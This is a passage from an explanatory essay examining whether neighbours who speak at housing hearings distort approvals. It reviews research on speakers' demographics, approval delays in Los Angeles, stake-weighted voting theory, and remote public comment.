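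Hankinson tested this on people who had just voted in San Francisco's November 2015 election. One ballot measure proposed halting most market-rate building for at least eighteen months in the Mission District, a neighbourhood that was rapidly getting more expensive. Outside the polling stations, Hankinson's team asked 1,660 voters whether they would support 10% more housing in the city and a similar ban in their own neighbourhood, as two separate questions.

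| San Francisco voters, 2015 | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for 10% more housing in the city | 73% | 84% |
| Would vote for a ban in their own neighbourhood | 40% | 62% |

Renters supported new housing in general more than owners did, but they were also more opposed to it nearby. Even among the renters who wanted 10% more housing, 52% would have supported the ban. Concern about house prices can't explain this, because these renters had no house to protect.

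According to Hankinson, residents who want more housing overall but not near them would approve it in a single citywide vote. They could still turn down every building if the city decided project by project, one neighbourhood at a time.

### Appearance, newcomers and developers

The attendance rule can cover motives other than money if "stake" means whatever a person would pay to stop the building. But the rule would then explain any turnout, because anyone who turned up must have had a large enough stake. It also assumes that people know their stake. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobzija object that the standard argument assumes renters and owners understand how a policy would affect them. According to the Niskanen Center's introduction to its interview with Elmendorf, their research found that the public does not believe more supply would lower prices. A renter who thinks this way does not expect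 to gain the $10, and may even expect to lose.

Some people oppose a building because they think it is wrong for the place. A woman in Hudson, Massachusetts, worried at a hearing about "how this doesn't fit in". Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla (2026) argue in *How sociotropic aesthetic judgments drive opposition to dense housing development* that such remarks are often sincere, rather than a cover for worries about house prices. Most voters in their surveys thought that dense buildings didn't suit low-density neighbourhoods, including ones where they didn't live. Homeowners in areas that were already dense largely supported more dense building nearby, and people in dense neighbourhoods preferred to have it on their own block rather than in a leafy suburb. Owners who cared only about their own investment would have little reason to give these answers.

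Other people object to who would move in. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024), in *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*, asked nearly 600 Bostonians about nearby housing and offered some of them hypothetical compensation. The offer raised support for market-rate housing but not for affordable housing. If neighbours only wanted to be repaid for a loss, it should have raised support for both. Dislike of poorer newcomers is one possible reason for the difference, though the result alone can't establish that.

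The motives are hard to separate even within one comment. A woman in Dighton, Massachusetts, complained that a multi-family building would lower the value of nearby homes, and added that those homes were all single-family and owner-occupied. She may have been worried about her investment, the look of the street or having tenants for neighbours, and quite possibly about all three.

At many hearings, the developer is the only person speaking for the building, and people's feelings about developers can add to the opposition. *The Symbolic Politics of Housing*, also by Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla, argues that owning a home often does not predict what people think of housing policy, and that their feelings about the groups a policy brings to mind matter more. *Opposition to development or opposition to developers?*, by Monkkonen and Manville (2019), tested one such feeling on over 1,300 people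 in Los Angeles County. Opposition to a new building rose by 20 percentage points when people learned that the developer was likely to make a large profit.

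## Do hearings and case-by-case review delay or reduce housing?

Hearings and case-by-case review could reduce housing in two ways. Speakers might persuade officials to refuse or shrink a project, or the process might take so long that developers build less, whatever anyone says. The evidence is strongest that review causes delay. Delay probably reduces building, at least in Los Angeles, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Studies of votes find only a correlation between comments and votes, and the record of California's councils seems at first to suggest that opposition hardly matters.

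### Comments and approvals in San Francisco

*Public Comment and Public Policy*, by the political scientist Alexander Sahn, examines about 42,500 comments from the minutes of San Francisco's Planning Commission. Sahn matched roughly half of the commenters to public records, according to *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing. An earlier draft covered 963 hearings between 1998 and 2022. California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022) reports that commenters in that draft were on average 21 years older than the median resident and much more likely to live in a single-family home assessed at 25% above the local median. Assessed home value is closer to a measure of wealth than anything in the Boston data.

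People who lived near a project were more likely to comment on it, and their comments tended to be negative. Comments from further away tended to be positive or neutral.

Sahn then compared the comments for and against each project at hearings on conditional use authorisations and variances with the commission's vote. Projects with more support were more likely to be approved, and those with more opposition were more likely to be delayed or refused. In the Abundance Podcast's *Alexander Sahn on Exclusionary Zoning*, Sahn called the relationship "pretty strong" but would not say for certain that opponents' comments counted for more than supporters'. Outcomes matched the preferences of white commenters and neighbourhood groups more closely than those of commenters from other racial groups or pro-housing groups.

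None of this proves that the comments caused the decisions. Yonk, who studied the planning commission in Ventura, California, assumed that a commissioner's vote could depend on the staff's recommendation, the commissioner's own opinion and public input. The same flaw in a project may affect all three. If a developer proposes a blank wall beside a playground, forty neighbours may object, the staff may recommend refusal and the commissioners may dislike it too. Unpopular projects would then do badly even if the commissioners ignored every speaker. A better test would need something that kept people away from the hearing without changing the project, such as a storm that night.

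The correlation could also understate the neighbours' influence. A developer who expects opposition may remove two storeys before the hearing, and the commission may then approve the building over the remaining objections. The data would show an approval despite opposition, even though the neighbours had already got much of what they wanted.

### Toronto's councillors

Fang, Stewart and Tyndall (2023), in *Homeowner politics and housing supply*, studied how Toronto councillors voted on housing bills between 2009 and 2020. They used machine learning to identify the bills, and linked the votes to information about each councillor's ward. Councillors who represented more homeowners opposed more housing bills. They were also more likely to oppose a large development if it was in their own ward.

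The working-paper version, *Homeowner Politics and Housing Supply*, stated that representing more homeowners causes a councillor to oppose more bills. The published abstract reports only a correlation, which is safer because a ward with many homeowners may elect people who already dislike towers. That explains the own-ward result less well, since someone who dislikes towers in general should oppose them across the city.

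Toronto's councillors therefore probably respond to their constituents, though not necessarily to what people say at hearings. They may be thinking of the next election. Fang told the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business that homeowners can put more pressure on councillors because most renters are temporary.

Which officials hold the power to decide may also matter. *How Partisanship in Cities Influences Housing Policy* used close elections in large American cities to estimate the effect of a mayor's party. Electing a Democrat led to more multifamily housing, mainly in cities where the council had less power over land use. One possible reason is that a mayor answers to the whole city, while many councillors answer to a single district.

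### Why does almost every vote pass?

Martin and Venugopal found that only about 1% of votes in their 115 California councils failed. We would expect more failures if hostile comments sank projects. They also found that 87% of the votes were unanimous, whereas only about 10% of recorded votes in recent Congresses had no votes against.

Martin and Venugopal suspected an error in the unanimous share and checked for it. Councils often pass a batch of routine items in a single vote, but counting each batch as one vote lowered the share only to 85.5%. Leaving out ceremonial business, such as proclamations, made no difference. Final decisions were unanimous more often (88%) than procedural votes (78%).

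These figures cover all council business, and land use is more contentious than most of it. The shares that Martin and Venugopal report for each topic imply that about 81% of land-use votes were unanimous, a surprising amount of agreement on a subject that draws so many speakers. In about 7% of land-use votes, one councillor could have changed the result or produced a tie, compared with 3% for infrastructure. Planning commissions and city staff also decide many projects that never reach a council, so the 1% is not a refusal rate for housing.

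Perhaps councils listen and then approve the project anyway. Or perhaps the projects that would lose never come to a vote, because developers withdraw them, shrink them or don't propose them. Vote counts alone can't show how much each explanation applies.

A hypothetical city has 100 sites that could each hold 50 homes, or 5,000 in all. Developers consider twenty of the sites too risky to try, and they withdraw ten more projects after a bad first hearing. Of the seventy projects that reach a vote, thirty have been cut to 30 homes each. The council refuses one of the full-sized projects and approves the rest. It has refused only 1.4% of the projects it voted on, but the city gets 2,850 homes instead of 5,000. The votes would be the same if those seventy projects, at those sizes, were the only ones ever worth building, so the refusal rate alone can't show how many homes the review process prevented.

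The useful evidence is therefore about what happens before the vote. Sahn told the Abundance Podcast that San Francisco's hearings were less controversial than the famous cases suggest. The commission was more likely to delay a project, shrink it or obtain a benefit that a neighbour had asked for than to block it. Large developers hire consultants who know the city's politics, and they probably talk to neighbourhood groups before they apply. Sahn thinks much of the negotiation happens at this stage, where researchers can't measure it systematically.

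*Neighborhood Defenders* (Einstein, Glick and Palmer, 2020) describes similar bargaining in Massachusetts. *The Public Meeting Paradox* (Cuttner, Hübert and Montagnes, 2024) cites the book's evidence that hearings often lead to costly delays and smaller compromise projects. Developers commission extra studies and change their plans to placate the neighbours. If opponents sue, a building permit may expire during the case.

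One of the book's cases is the redevelopment of St. Aidan's Church in Brookline, next to Boston. Opponents hired a specialist in church law to challenge the Catholic archdiocese's right to sell the property, and 75 residents sued. The two sides eventually settled, but the dispute delayed the project by a year, and a count of failed votes would not include it.

The case studies and Sahn's account support the view that developers adapt before the vote. They don't establish how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to study a dispute like the one over St. Aidan's than a quiet approval. It is also hard to count the buildings that developers never proposed.

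### Could a hostile hearing lead to more housing?

Cuttner and colleagues argue that it could. In their mathematical model, the developer mainly fears a lawsuit and can use a meeting to find out who might sue.

Suppose a developer can make $300,000 by building eight homes, which nobody would sue over, or $500,000 by building twelve. (These figures are invented.) There is a 60% chance that a determined neighbour would sue over the twelve homes, which would cut the profit to $100,000. Without a meeting, the developer builds eight, because twelve would earn only $260,000 on average. With a meeting, the developer can build twelve if no determined opponent turns up and eight if one does, which raises the average to 9.6 homes.

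In the model, the developer prefers a hearing full of opponents, because supporters won't sue, and when many of them speak it is harder to tell how angry the neighbours are.

Cuttner and colleagues acknowledge that the model has important limits. It assumes that officials at the meeting can't reject the project, and that neighbours can't use the meeting to find allies and share the cost of a lawyer. It therefore doesn't describe Massachusetts special-permit hearings very well, because there two hostile members of a five-member board can stop a building. But it suggests that a city that abolishes hearings while keeping the right to sue may make developers more cautious.

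### How much longer does review take?

Buildings that need a discretionary vote tend to be larger and more complicated than by-right ones, so they might take longer even if nobody came to the hearing. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by using Los Angeles's Transit-Oriented Communities programme, which lets developers near public transport build more if they include affordable homes. The programme let many large projects use by-right approval, so the paper could compare them with large projects that went through discretionary review.

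Among roughly 350 multifamily projects that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020, by-right projects got theirs 28% faster than discretionary ones, after allowing for differences in the buildings and neighbourhoods. If a discretionary project took 600 days, a similar by-right one would take about 430. Approval times also varied less for by-right projects, which makes it easier for developers to plan.

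Manville and colleagues acknowledge some selection bias. The programme didn't assign projects at random, and developers who took the by-right route may have had easier sites, more experience or more reason to hurry, so the true effect could be smaller than 28%. But the data include only projects that got permits. If neighbours delayed a project until the developer gave up, it isn't counted, which makes discretionary review look quicker than it was.

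Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, found a similar gap in a larger dataset. It covers 2,677 multifamily projects that received building permits in Los Angeles between January 2010 and November 2022, excluding those whose permits had closed or expired. Approval took an average of 652 days from the developer's first application to the building permit. For finished projects, construction took another 863 days.

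By-right projects spent 197 fewer days in approval than otherwise similar projects, or about 30% of the average approval time. This is close to the other study's 28%, but the two studies probably share many projects, so they are not independent. Gabriel and Kung also estimated how much extra time was associated with particular requirements.

| Requirement | Extra days in approval | Extra days in construction |
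|---|---|---|
| Full environmental impact report | 504 | No clear difference |
| Any entitlement (not by right) | 197 | No clear difference |
| City Planning Commission approval | 193 | 125 |
| Site Plan Review (triggered by 50 or more homes) | 106 | No clear difference |
| New underground power circuit | 69 | 176 |

The environmental report is the slowest requirement, but only 28 of the 2,677 projects needed one. Developers also face a lot of uncertainty about how long a project will take. A quarter of the finished projects took less than 2.6 years from application to completion, and a quarter took more than 4.8. The characteristics that Gabriel and Kung could observe explained only about 26% of the variation.

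Neither study isolates the neighbours' contribution. Discretionary review includes a hearing, staff reports, environmental paperwork and a wait for a place on the agenda. Even by-right projects need building permits, which can take a long time. The Florence Towne Apartments, a building of 51 affordable homes in South Los Angeles, spent 465 days in approval. The planning department took 119 of those days to grant the entitlements, and the building department took 323 to issue the permit.

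### Does delay mean fewer homes?

Delay doesn't automatically reduce the number of homes, since a delayed building may still be built. Gabriel and Kung estimate that cutting approval times and their uncertainty by 25% would have raised housing production in Los Angeles by at least 11.9%, or by 33.0% with new projects included. The 11.9% figure is more reliable, but it is easy to misread.

To reach it, Gabriel and Kung asked how many more homes the city would have finished by 28 November 2022 if every approval had taken 25% less time. Suppose a developer applied on 1 January 2019, waited 800 days for approval and then needed 700 days to build. The building would open in February 2023, too late to count. With the shorter approval time, it would open in July 2022 and be included. They did this calculation for every project, using a statistical model to estimate when the unfinished ones would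 be complete. The city had actually finished 71,532 homes by that date, and faster approvals would have added 8,478. Shortening the average wait without reducing the uncertainty would have added 10.3%, while reducing only the uncertainty would have added 2.2%.

Gabriel and Kung describe the 11.9% as a lower bound on the increase in the rate of production. That seems too strong, because the calculation holds the number of projects fixed, so the 8,478 extra homes would have opened later anyway. If developers start the same number of homes every year and finish them all, the city will eventually complete that number every year, however quick the approvals are. A lasting increase requires developers to start more projects.

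Their theoretical model offers one reason why developers would. A developer can handle only so much work at once, so finishing one project sooner frees time and money for the next. For each developer, the long-run rate is:

homes finished per year = G ÷ (1 + A × G)

In Los Angeles, a home takes about 3.9 years on average to go from application to completion, if each project is counted once. Approval takes up about 37% of that time, so cutting it by a quarter would shorten the total by about 9%. Developers who moved straight from one project to the next would then finish about 10% more homes a year. If they typically spent two years looking for the next project, the gain would be about 6.5%. By this rough calculation, the permanent gain from quicker turnover is somewhat smaller than 11.9%.

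Faster approval should also raise G, because it makes more projects worth starting. Developers bear costs while they wait and aren't paid until they sell. Most also dislike risk, so an unpredictable wait deters them even if the average wait is tolerable.

Gabriel and Kung measured this effect by following Los Angeles's fifteen council districts over time. Developers started more projects in a district when recent approvals there had been quicker and more predictable. By their estimates, cutting both the average approval time and its uncertainty by 25% would increase starts by 20.9%. The paper combines this with the 11.9% gain to get its headline figure of 33.0%, although the method it describes, multiplying the two gains, would give about 35%.

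The evidence on starts is weaker. Without adjustments for district and year, the relationship is small enough to be due to chance. The data also include only projects that had a permit by November 2022. Many recent applications in slow districts would still have been waiting then, so those districts would seem to have fewer starts even if developers had applied just as often. The opposite bias is also possible, because a rush of applications can slow approvals and hide some of the effect.

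Gabriel and Kung estimate that a shorter average wait, with no change in uncertainty, would increase housing starts by 11.4%. They cite a financial model by Casey and colleagues with a similar result, in which 25% faster approvals in Los Angeles made 9.8% more homes financially feasible. Faster approval would probably produce more housing in Los Angeles, but the 33% is not a forecast. It doesn't allow for opponents finding other ways to delay a project, or for new homes lowering prices and making later projects less profitable.

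Some of the buildings that opponents stop may go up elsewhere. Foster and Warren (2025), in *Why participation?*, model a developer who always builds somewhere, so opposition affects only the location. They assume this for convenience and recognise that opponents do prevent many projects. But counting every cancelled building as lost housing assumes that none of them go up elsewhere.

Making every multifamily project in Los Angeles by-right would cut average approval time by roughly 25%. About 52% of the projects needed at least one entitlement, and saving 197 days on each of those would have reduced the average by about 16%. Also removing the extra days associated with particular reviews, such as City Planning Commission approval, brings the reduction to about 25%. This calculation assumes that the reviews caused all of the extra time. Gabriel and Kung warn against reading their estimates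 that way, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

### Zoning, interest rates and power cables

Even the most optimistic estimate leaves most of Los Angeles's shortage unexplained. The state's target is for the city to add 457,000 homes between 2021 and 2029. The city produced 84,000 between 2010 and 2019. A 33% increase would bring that to about 112,000, or a quarter of the target.

Zoning limits are probably a larger cause of scarcity in many places, because quick approval doesn't help someone who wants to build apartments where the rules forbid them. Sahn studied 125 of the largest American cities and told the Abundance Podcast that the median city allows multifamily housing on only 12% of its residential land.

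Neighbours also speak at hearings on zoning changes, so participation can affect zoning, but zoning has other causes too. Sahn found that the cities whose Black populations grew most between 1940 and 1970 now allow multifamily housing on less of their land. Sahn argues that single-family zoning replaced openly racial rules that the courts and Congress had struck down. Many of these cities have more renters than owners, so Sahn doubts that a small group of homeowners can explain the pattern.

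Interest rates and construction costs help determine whether a permitted building is worth starting. The Los Angeles studies can't show whether these factors matter more than approval times, because developers across the city face much the same interest rates at any given moment, and Gabriel and Kung could not find reliable cost data for a representative set of projects.

These causes also interact. If a developer has borrowed $5 million to buy land, an extra 197 days adds about $108,000 in interest at 4% and about $216,000 at 8%. Gabriel and Kung's model also implies that delay does more damage when interest rates are high. But if rates are high enough, quick approval achieves little.

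Other delays have nothing to do with neighbours. Gabriel and Kung compared causes by multiplying the time each one added by the number of homes affected. In Los Angeles, requiring an entitlement caused delay equivalent to 48,085 homes arriving a year late, and new underground power circuits caused delay equivalent to 46,957. O'Neill and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Examining Local Law, Policy, and Planning Practice on Development in San Francisco* that reforming zoning and entitlements would not be enough to meet the city's housing targets. Projects that already had entitlements still faced inconsistent permit decisions, staffing problems and poor coordination between city agencies.

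## Is this capture, or protection for the people with most at stake?

"Capture" implies that someone has more influence than they ought to have, so whether the word applies depends on a moral judgement as well as on the evidence about hearings. Opponents of new housing can delay or shrink a project, but tenants who expose an illegal eviction also change what gets built, and few people would complain about that.

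### The charge

Part of the charge is factual: the speakers want different things from the public, and they change what gets built. The evidence for both is incomplete. Critics who call the process captured also rely on two moral claims:

1. Housing approval exists to serve a wider public than the people who live near the site.
2. The neighbours aren't entitled to as much influence as they have.

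Model Citizen's newsletter essay *There's Nothing Especially Democratic about Local Control of Land Use* supports the capture view with a legal point. Cities regulate land with power that the state has delegated to them, and the essay calls homeowners' hold over that power "homevoter regulatory capture". Vital City's *Local Democracy is Land-Use Policy* argues that New York's institutions amplify residents near a proposed building and shut out everyone else. Those shut out include people who want to move in, as well as employers and unions that would gain from more construction but don't care much about any one project.

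Planetizen's *How Democratic Is Zoning?* adds that lawsuits are even less democratic than hearings, because they may need only one or two plaintiffs. This objection is stronger against suits that succeed through delay, whatever their merits, than against lawsuits in general, since courts exist partly so that one person with a good case can defeat a majority.

Defenders of neighbours' rights mostly argue that neighbours are entitled to their influence.

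### The case for the neighbours

Neighbours put up with problems that other people don't, such as lost light and years of construction noise. In *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, the philosopher Travis Quigley (2023) makes a sympathetic case for protecting them. (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) American governments encourage people to plan their lives around a home, through thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages and a tax deduction for mortgage interest. Someone who bought a house under these rules, expecting the area to stay roughly as it was, did nothing wrong. Quigley therefore thinks the state should give such plans some weight, even if the housing rules behind them were moderately unjust. Otherwise nobody's plans would count, because no rules are perfectly just.

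But Quigley argues that neighbours deserve consideration without having control over what gets built. Other people's needs can outweigh neighbours' expectations, and Quigley suggests that money might be a better remedy than a say in the decision. The argument also treats renters less generously, because it assumes that people rent to avoid committing to a place. Some do, but others rent because they can't afford to buy, and someone who has rented on a street for thirty years has probably built more of a life around it than someone who bought a home there two years ago.

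A related defence of giving neighbours a say is that they are attached to the place. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) treats such attachment as part of a good life, but adds that both rich and poor people have an interest in it. Someone who grew up in the neighbourhood and can no longer afford to live there may love it as much as anyone at the hearing.

Neighbours also know things officials don't, such as which road floods. Without them, a board may have only the developer's consultants to rely on. This is a good reason to ask neighbours for information, but not necessarily to let them block the project. Someone also has to check what they say. Cuttner and colleagues cite research finding that courts have accepted "junk science" traffic analyses as sufficient grounds to refuse a project.

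Tenant activists make a more specific argument, that hearings help expose bad landlords. Under Mayor London Breed, San Francisco's Planning Commission voted 4–3 to let the planning director approve, without a hearing, housing that uses a state density bonus. The bonus allows a larger building in return for some affordable homes. Projects that forced out tenants don't qualify, but the city had no rental registry to check for this, according to 48 Hills' *Planning Commission agrees to end public input on many housing developments*. Theresa Flandrich, a tenant activist from North Beach, told the commissioners that she had brought them evidence of people trying to abuse the law. Commissioner Kathrin Moore agreed that the commission had worked well by "synthesizing comments from the public with information from the staff".

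A registry would be more reliable than waiting for an activist to notice an eviction. San Francisco ended the hearings without a registry in place, so the activists' objection to that decision seems sound, but that doesn't mean every project needs a hearing. Hearings also protect tenants poorly where only owners are notified by letter. The law professor Sarah Schindler told The Urbanist (2025) that the law treats tenants as "second-class citizens" in many other ways too.

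Neighbours can also win concessions at hearings, such as more trees or a lower roof. They get the benefit, while future residents, who weren't there to bargain, may bear part of the cost.

During urban renewal, cities razed poor and Black neighbourhoods whose residents had little say. That history is a strong argument for giving people power over the demolition of their own homes, but a weaker one for giving homeowners power over apartments on a car park. White people and homeowners are overrepresented among those who use participation rights today.

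In *Differentiating Exclusionary Tendencies*, the law professor John Infranca (2020) finds a "modest case", based partly on this history, for giving more deference to opposition in poorer neighbourhoods than in rich ones. Infranca also quotes Gerald Frug's awkward comparison between suburbs that use zoning to keep poorer people out and cities that restrict the conversion of rental buildings into condominiums to keep richer people out. Both preserve a community by excluding outsiders. Infranca would rather give existing owners and tenants a share of the value that new building creates than hold more hearings.

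### Who is affected?

Many of these arguments assume that people should have a say in what affects them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's code of law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970 and thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw how far it could extend. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

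Neighbours of a building site clearly qualify, but so do the people who would live in the building and renters across the region whose rents depend on how much gets built. Nothing in the principle limits it to people within 300 feet or inside the town boundary. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that states shouldn't decide on border controls alone, because the controls greatly affect the people they keep out. A town that refuses apartments has a similar, though milder, effect on people who would have moved there.

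In Fung and Gray's book, Anna Stilz objects that the principle can undermine self-government. She argues that a group with shared values and priorities should be able to run its own affairs, which it can't do if everyone it affects has influence over it. A town could defend its zoning this way. But her argument works best for groups that actually share a political will, and a town whose renters and owners disagree about housing may not be one of them.

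Joseph Carens, another contributor, thinks that in immigration, what is decided matters more than who takes part in deciding. If the same is true of housing, and keeping people out of a prosperous town is unjust, then even a perfectly representative vote to keep them out would be unjust.

Would-be residents rarely attend hearings, but Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without attending. The law can require officials to consider how a decision affects people who aren't there.

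### Should a bigger stake bring a bigger say?

Neighbours might accept that housing decisions affect other people but reply that they themselves are affected more. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. Equal votes are fair in a national election because everyone has roughly the same amount at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake impose large losses on others.

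Their voting rule gives each person a weight, which for a choice between building and not building is:

weight = | f(life if built) − f(life if not built) |

Here "life" measures how well the person's life goes, and f rises more slowly the better off someone already is, so the same change counts for more if it happens to someone worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes for their own interests, the option with more weighted votes always has the higher total of f. This is because each side's votes add up to exactly what its members stand to gain.

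The invented city from the attendance example shows how the weights matter. Forty adjacent households would each lose $5,000, and 200 others would each lose $500. This time, the 50,000 renters would each gain $5.50 instead of $10. For simplicity, the sums below count every dollar equally and leave out the developer.

| Who votes | Weight for the building | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
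| Current residents, one vote each | 50,000 | 240 | Approved |
| Current residents, weighted by stake | $275,000 | $300,000 | Refused |
| The same, plus twelve households from other towns that would each gain $3,000 | $311,000 | $300,000 | Approved |

Giving more weight to people with more at stake protects the neighbours from a large majority with little at stake. But counting future residents changes the result again, so neighbours can't consistently use this argument for themselves and leave future residents out.

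Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be useful even if officials could measure stakes this well, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

A harder problem is who decides what counts as a stake. At a 2022 meeting in Milton, Massachusetts, a planning board member wanted to know what property the applicants for a town committee owned, because "you should have some skin in the game". Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that older voting systems excluded people without property for partly similar reasons. They define stakes by how well people's lives go rather than by money, and feeling strongly about a building isn't enough to count as a stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also favour weighted votes but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights.

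Low attendance can make influence roughly proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that when a majority with little at stake doesn't vote, a minority with a lot at stake can win, as it should. This is probably the best theoretical defence of hearings dominated by neighbours. It fails when many small stakes add up to more than a few large ones, or when the people with large stakes can't attend, and both are often true of new housing.

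### A homeowner, a tenant and an engineer

Capture is about how a board responds, usually over many decisions, so one person hasn't captured a board just by speaking at a hearing. Three imaginary speakers illustrate when the word applies.

Suppose a homeowner objects that a building of twelve apartments will make it harder to park. The inconvenience is real but small, and the homeowner has every right to mention it. The board hears forty similar complaints, and nobody speaks for the future residents. It cuts the building to ten apartments to make room for more parking, so two households lose the chance of a home and the neighbours avoid a short walk. It seems fair to call this capture, especially if the board does it routinely. Quigley lists parking among the things people reasonably consider when they choose where to live, so the homeowner's objection deserves some weight, but not enough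 to justify losing two homes.

A tenant who opposes the demolition of their rent-controlled building could lose a home at a rent that isn't available anywhere else, which is a very large stake on almost any definition. A board that refuses the demolition hasn't been captured, even if the replacement would have held more homes, because the process exists partly to protect people from losing their homes. The interests of the replacement's would-be residents still count, and the case for refusal would be much weaker if the developer offered the tenant an equivalent home at the same rent.

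A tenant who opposes a new building on an empty lot nearby has a weaker case than one whose own building would be demolished, because the feared rise in rents may not happen. In one study that Infranca reviews, new market-rate buildings lowered nearby rents by 5 to 7% relative to comparable areas. But a study of New York found that certain new buildings raised the income of nearby rental buildings. Other researchers followed low-income children in New York from 2009 to 2015 and found that those in gentrifying neighbourhoods were no more likely to move than those elsewhere. However, about half of the city's rental homes had regulated rents, which may have helped families stay.

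An engineer who lives next door to a proposed building might find that the developer's drainage plan would flood the street. Even if the engineer is an elderly homeowner who hates the building, the fault is real, and the flooding would affect future residents too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should have influence by giving people good reasons, as the engineer does here, rather than by having extra votes. A board that responds by requiring a larger drain has not been captured, but one that refuses the whole building over a fault that a larger drain would fix is using the drainage as a pretext.

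### Do officials misread the room?

Officials may overestimate how well a hearing represents the public, or they may know it is unrepresentative and listen anyway because the speakers vote. Reforms that give officials better information would help only in the first case.

In *Discounting Accountability*, the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos writes that to hold politicians to account, voters must know what the politicians did, form a judgement of it, work out who was responsible, and vote accordingly. Most voters usually don't. People who comment at hearings may be among the few who do, and Sahn and Simko designed a study to find out in *Public Commenting and Accountability*. They ask past commenters whether they remember the position they took, what the officials decided, and whether the two matched. They then test whether officials who went against commenters lose those commenters'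 support, and count how often speakers openly threaten to withdraw it. Their conference abstract gives no results.

In the Boston figures, speakers vote far more often than other registered voters, so officials have reason to care about them. But there were only about 32 speakers per town over three years, too few to decide most elections alone. A politician who fears them must think they can influence other voters, or that many people who stayed at home agree with them.

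San Francisco's vote to end hearings looks more like politics than a misreading. The commissioners all heard the same speakers, but the four appointed by the mayor voted for the change and the three appointed by the Board of Supervisors voted against it. Each supervisor represents a single district, while the mayor represents the whole city. This was only one vote, and each side may have appointed people who already agreed with it.

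Boston University's *New Survey Examines Mayors' Views on Housing, Policy Solutions, and Political Constraints* (2026) reports that a large majority of the 115 mayors surveyed said more housing would reduce costs, but that mayors backed away from policies that would allow it. This fits political caution better than ignorance of the economics, though a mayor who is right about supply can still misjudge what voters want.

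Officials may also agree with the speakers already. Renters are under-represented among public officials, and Einstein, Ornstein and Palmer note in *Who Represents the Renters?* that owning a home affects people's views on housing. A council of homeowners might oppose apartments even without pressure from the speakers.

### Whom do residents want to hear from?

If the public objected to homeowners' dominance, the charge of capture would be easier to make. A survey of 13,619 people in 57 American cities suggests that many don't. de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer (2023), in *Who Should Make Decisions?*, asked city residents who should get priority to speak at a meeting about a housing development. Respondents could choose up to five of twelve kinds of people. These are some of the answers from those who received no other information first:

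| Possible speaker | Share who chose them |
|---|---|
| Long-time homeowner in the neighbourhood | 76.4% |
| Long-term renter in the neighbourhood | 50.9% |
| Manager of the company developing the building | 44.6% |
| Homeowner who bought two years ago | 38.8% |
| Renter who arrived two years ago | 23.2% |
| Person who grew up there and wants to return | 18.7% |
| Homeless person who wants to live there | 13.0% |
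| Resident of a nearby city who hopes to move in | 10.2% |

Renters also chose the long-time homeowner most often. But length of residence seems to matter more than ownership. Long-time owners were 38 points ahead of recent owners but only 26 points ahead of long-term renters, who were well ahead of recent owners.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that most residents want homeowners and long-time residents to have more influence, but they asked only who should speak first when time is short. A respondent who left out the would-be resident may still want the board to consider that person's interests. Public approval also wouldn't settle whether the arrangement is fair, since current residents have an interest in hearing from people like themselves.

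The researchers also told some respondents that people who speak at meetings are more likely to be white, male, older and homeowners. This raised the share who chose at least one renter by 2.7 percentage points, from 61%, but did not clearly change the share who chose at least one homeowner, which was 87%. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues suggest that reformers may have more success persuading the officials who write the rules than persuading the public.

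## Does making it easier to take part correct the imbalance?

Speaking at a hearing takes an evening. Taking part became easier when the pandemic moved meetings online in 2020, but the people who spoke were still unrepresentative. AI has since made written comments much easier to produce. That helps neighbours who can't afford a consultant, but it does less for people with little at stake in any one project, and it leaves officials less sure how many people are behind the letters they receive.

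### Hearings on Zoom

Einstein and colleagues followed up their Boston study by looking at who spoke at online housing meetings between March and September 2020. People could comment without leaving home, but the speakers were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than local voters. White people's share of the speakers was 13 percentage points higher than their share of voters. The gap was 22 points for people over 50 and 25 points for homeowners.

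At the boards' online meetings, 61% of speakers opposed the housing and 13% supported it, almost the same shares as in person. In 14 of the 36 towns compared, no comments were supportive. The one difference was that women were more likely than men to speak in favour online, but less likely in person.

Einstein and colleagues describe the online gaps as "remarkably similar" to the in-person ones, and note that some were larger. But they suspect that their figures may overstate the inequality of online meetings in normal times, because of the timing. The pandemic hit renters, parents of young children, and Black and Hispanic people especially hard, and they may have had no time for a zoning meeting on any platform. Many of the projects were also already under way, so their opponents may have organised before the meetings moved online. On the other hand, protests over racial injustice were drawing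 many people into politics that summer, and the housing meetings were still unrepresentative. Einstein and colleagues conclude that inconvenience is probably not the main reason some groups stay away.

### Cities that ended remote comment

California is a better test, because its cities moved meetings online together but returned to in-person meetings at different times. Martin and Venugopal found that 96 of the 115 cities they studied let people speak live by video or telephone at some point during the pandemic. By late 2024, 61 of those 96 had ended the option, the earliest in January 2021, and the other 35 still offered it.

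This created a natural experiment, in which events sort places into groups roughly at random. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that had ended remote comment with cities that had not yet done so, before and after the change. The comparison would mislead if cities ended remote comment because of who was using it. But city clerks often gave mundane reasons, such as an expired software contract, new advice from the city attorney, or strangers disrupting a call. A city's size, income, racial make-up and similar traits explained only about 3% of the variation in how long it kept remote comment.

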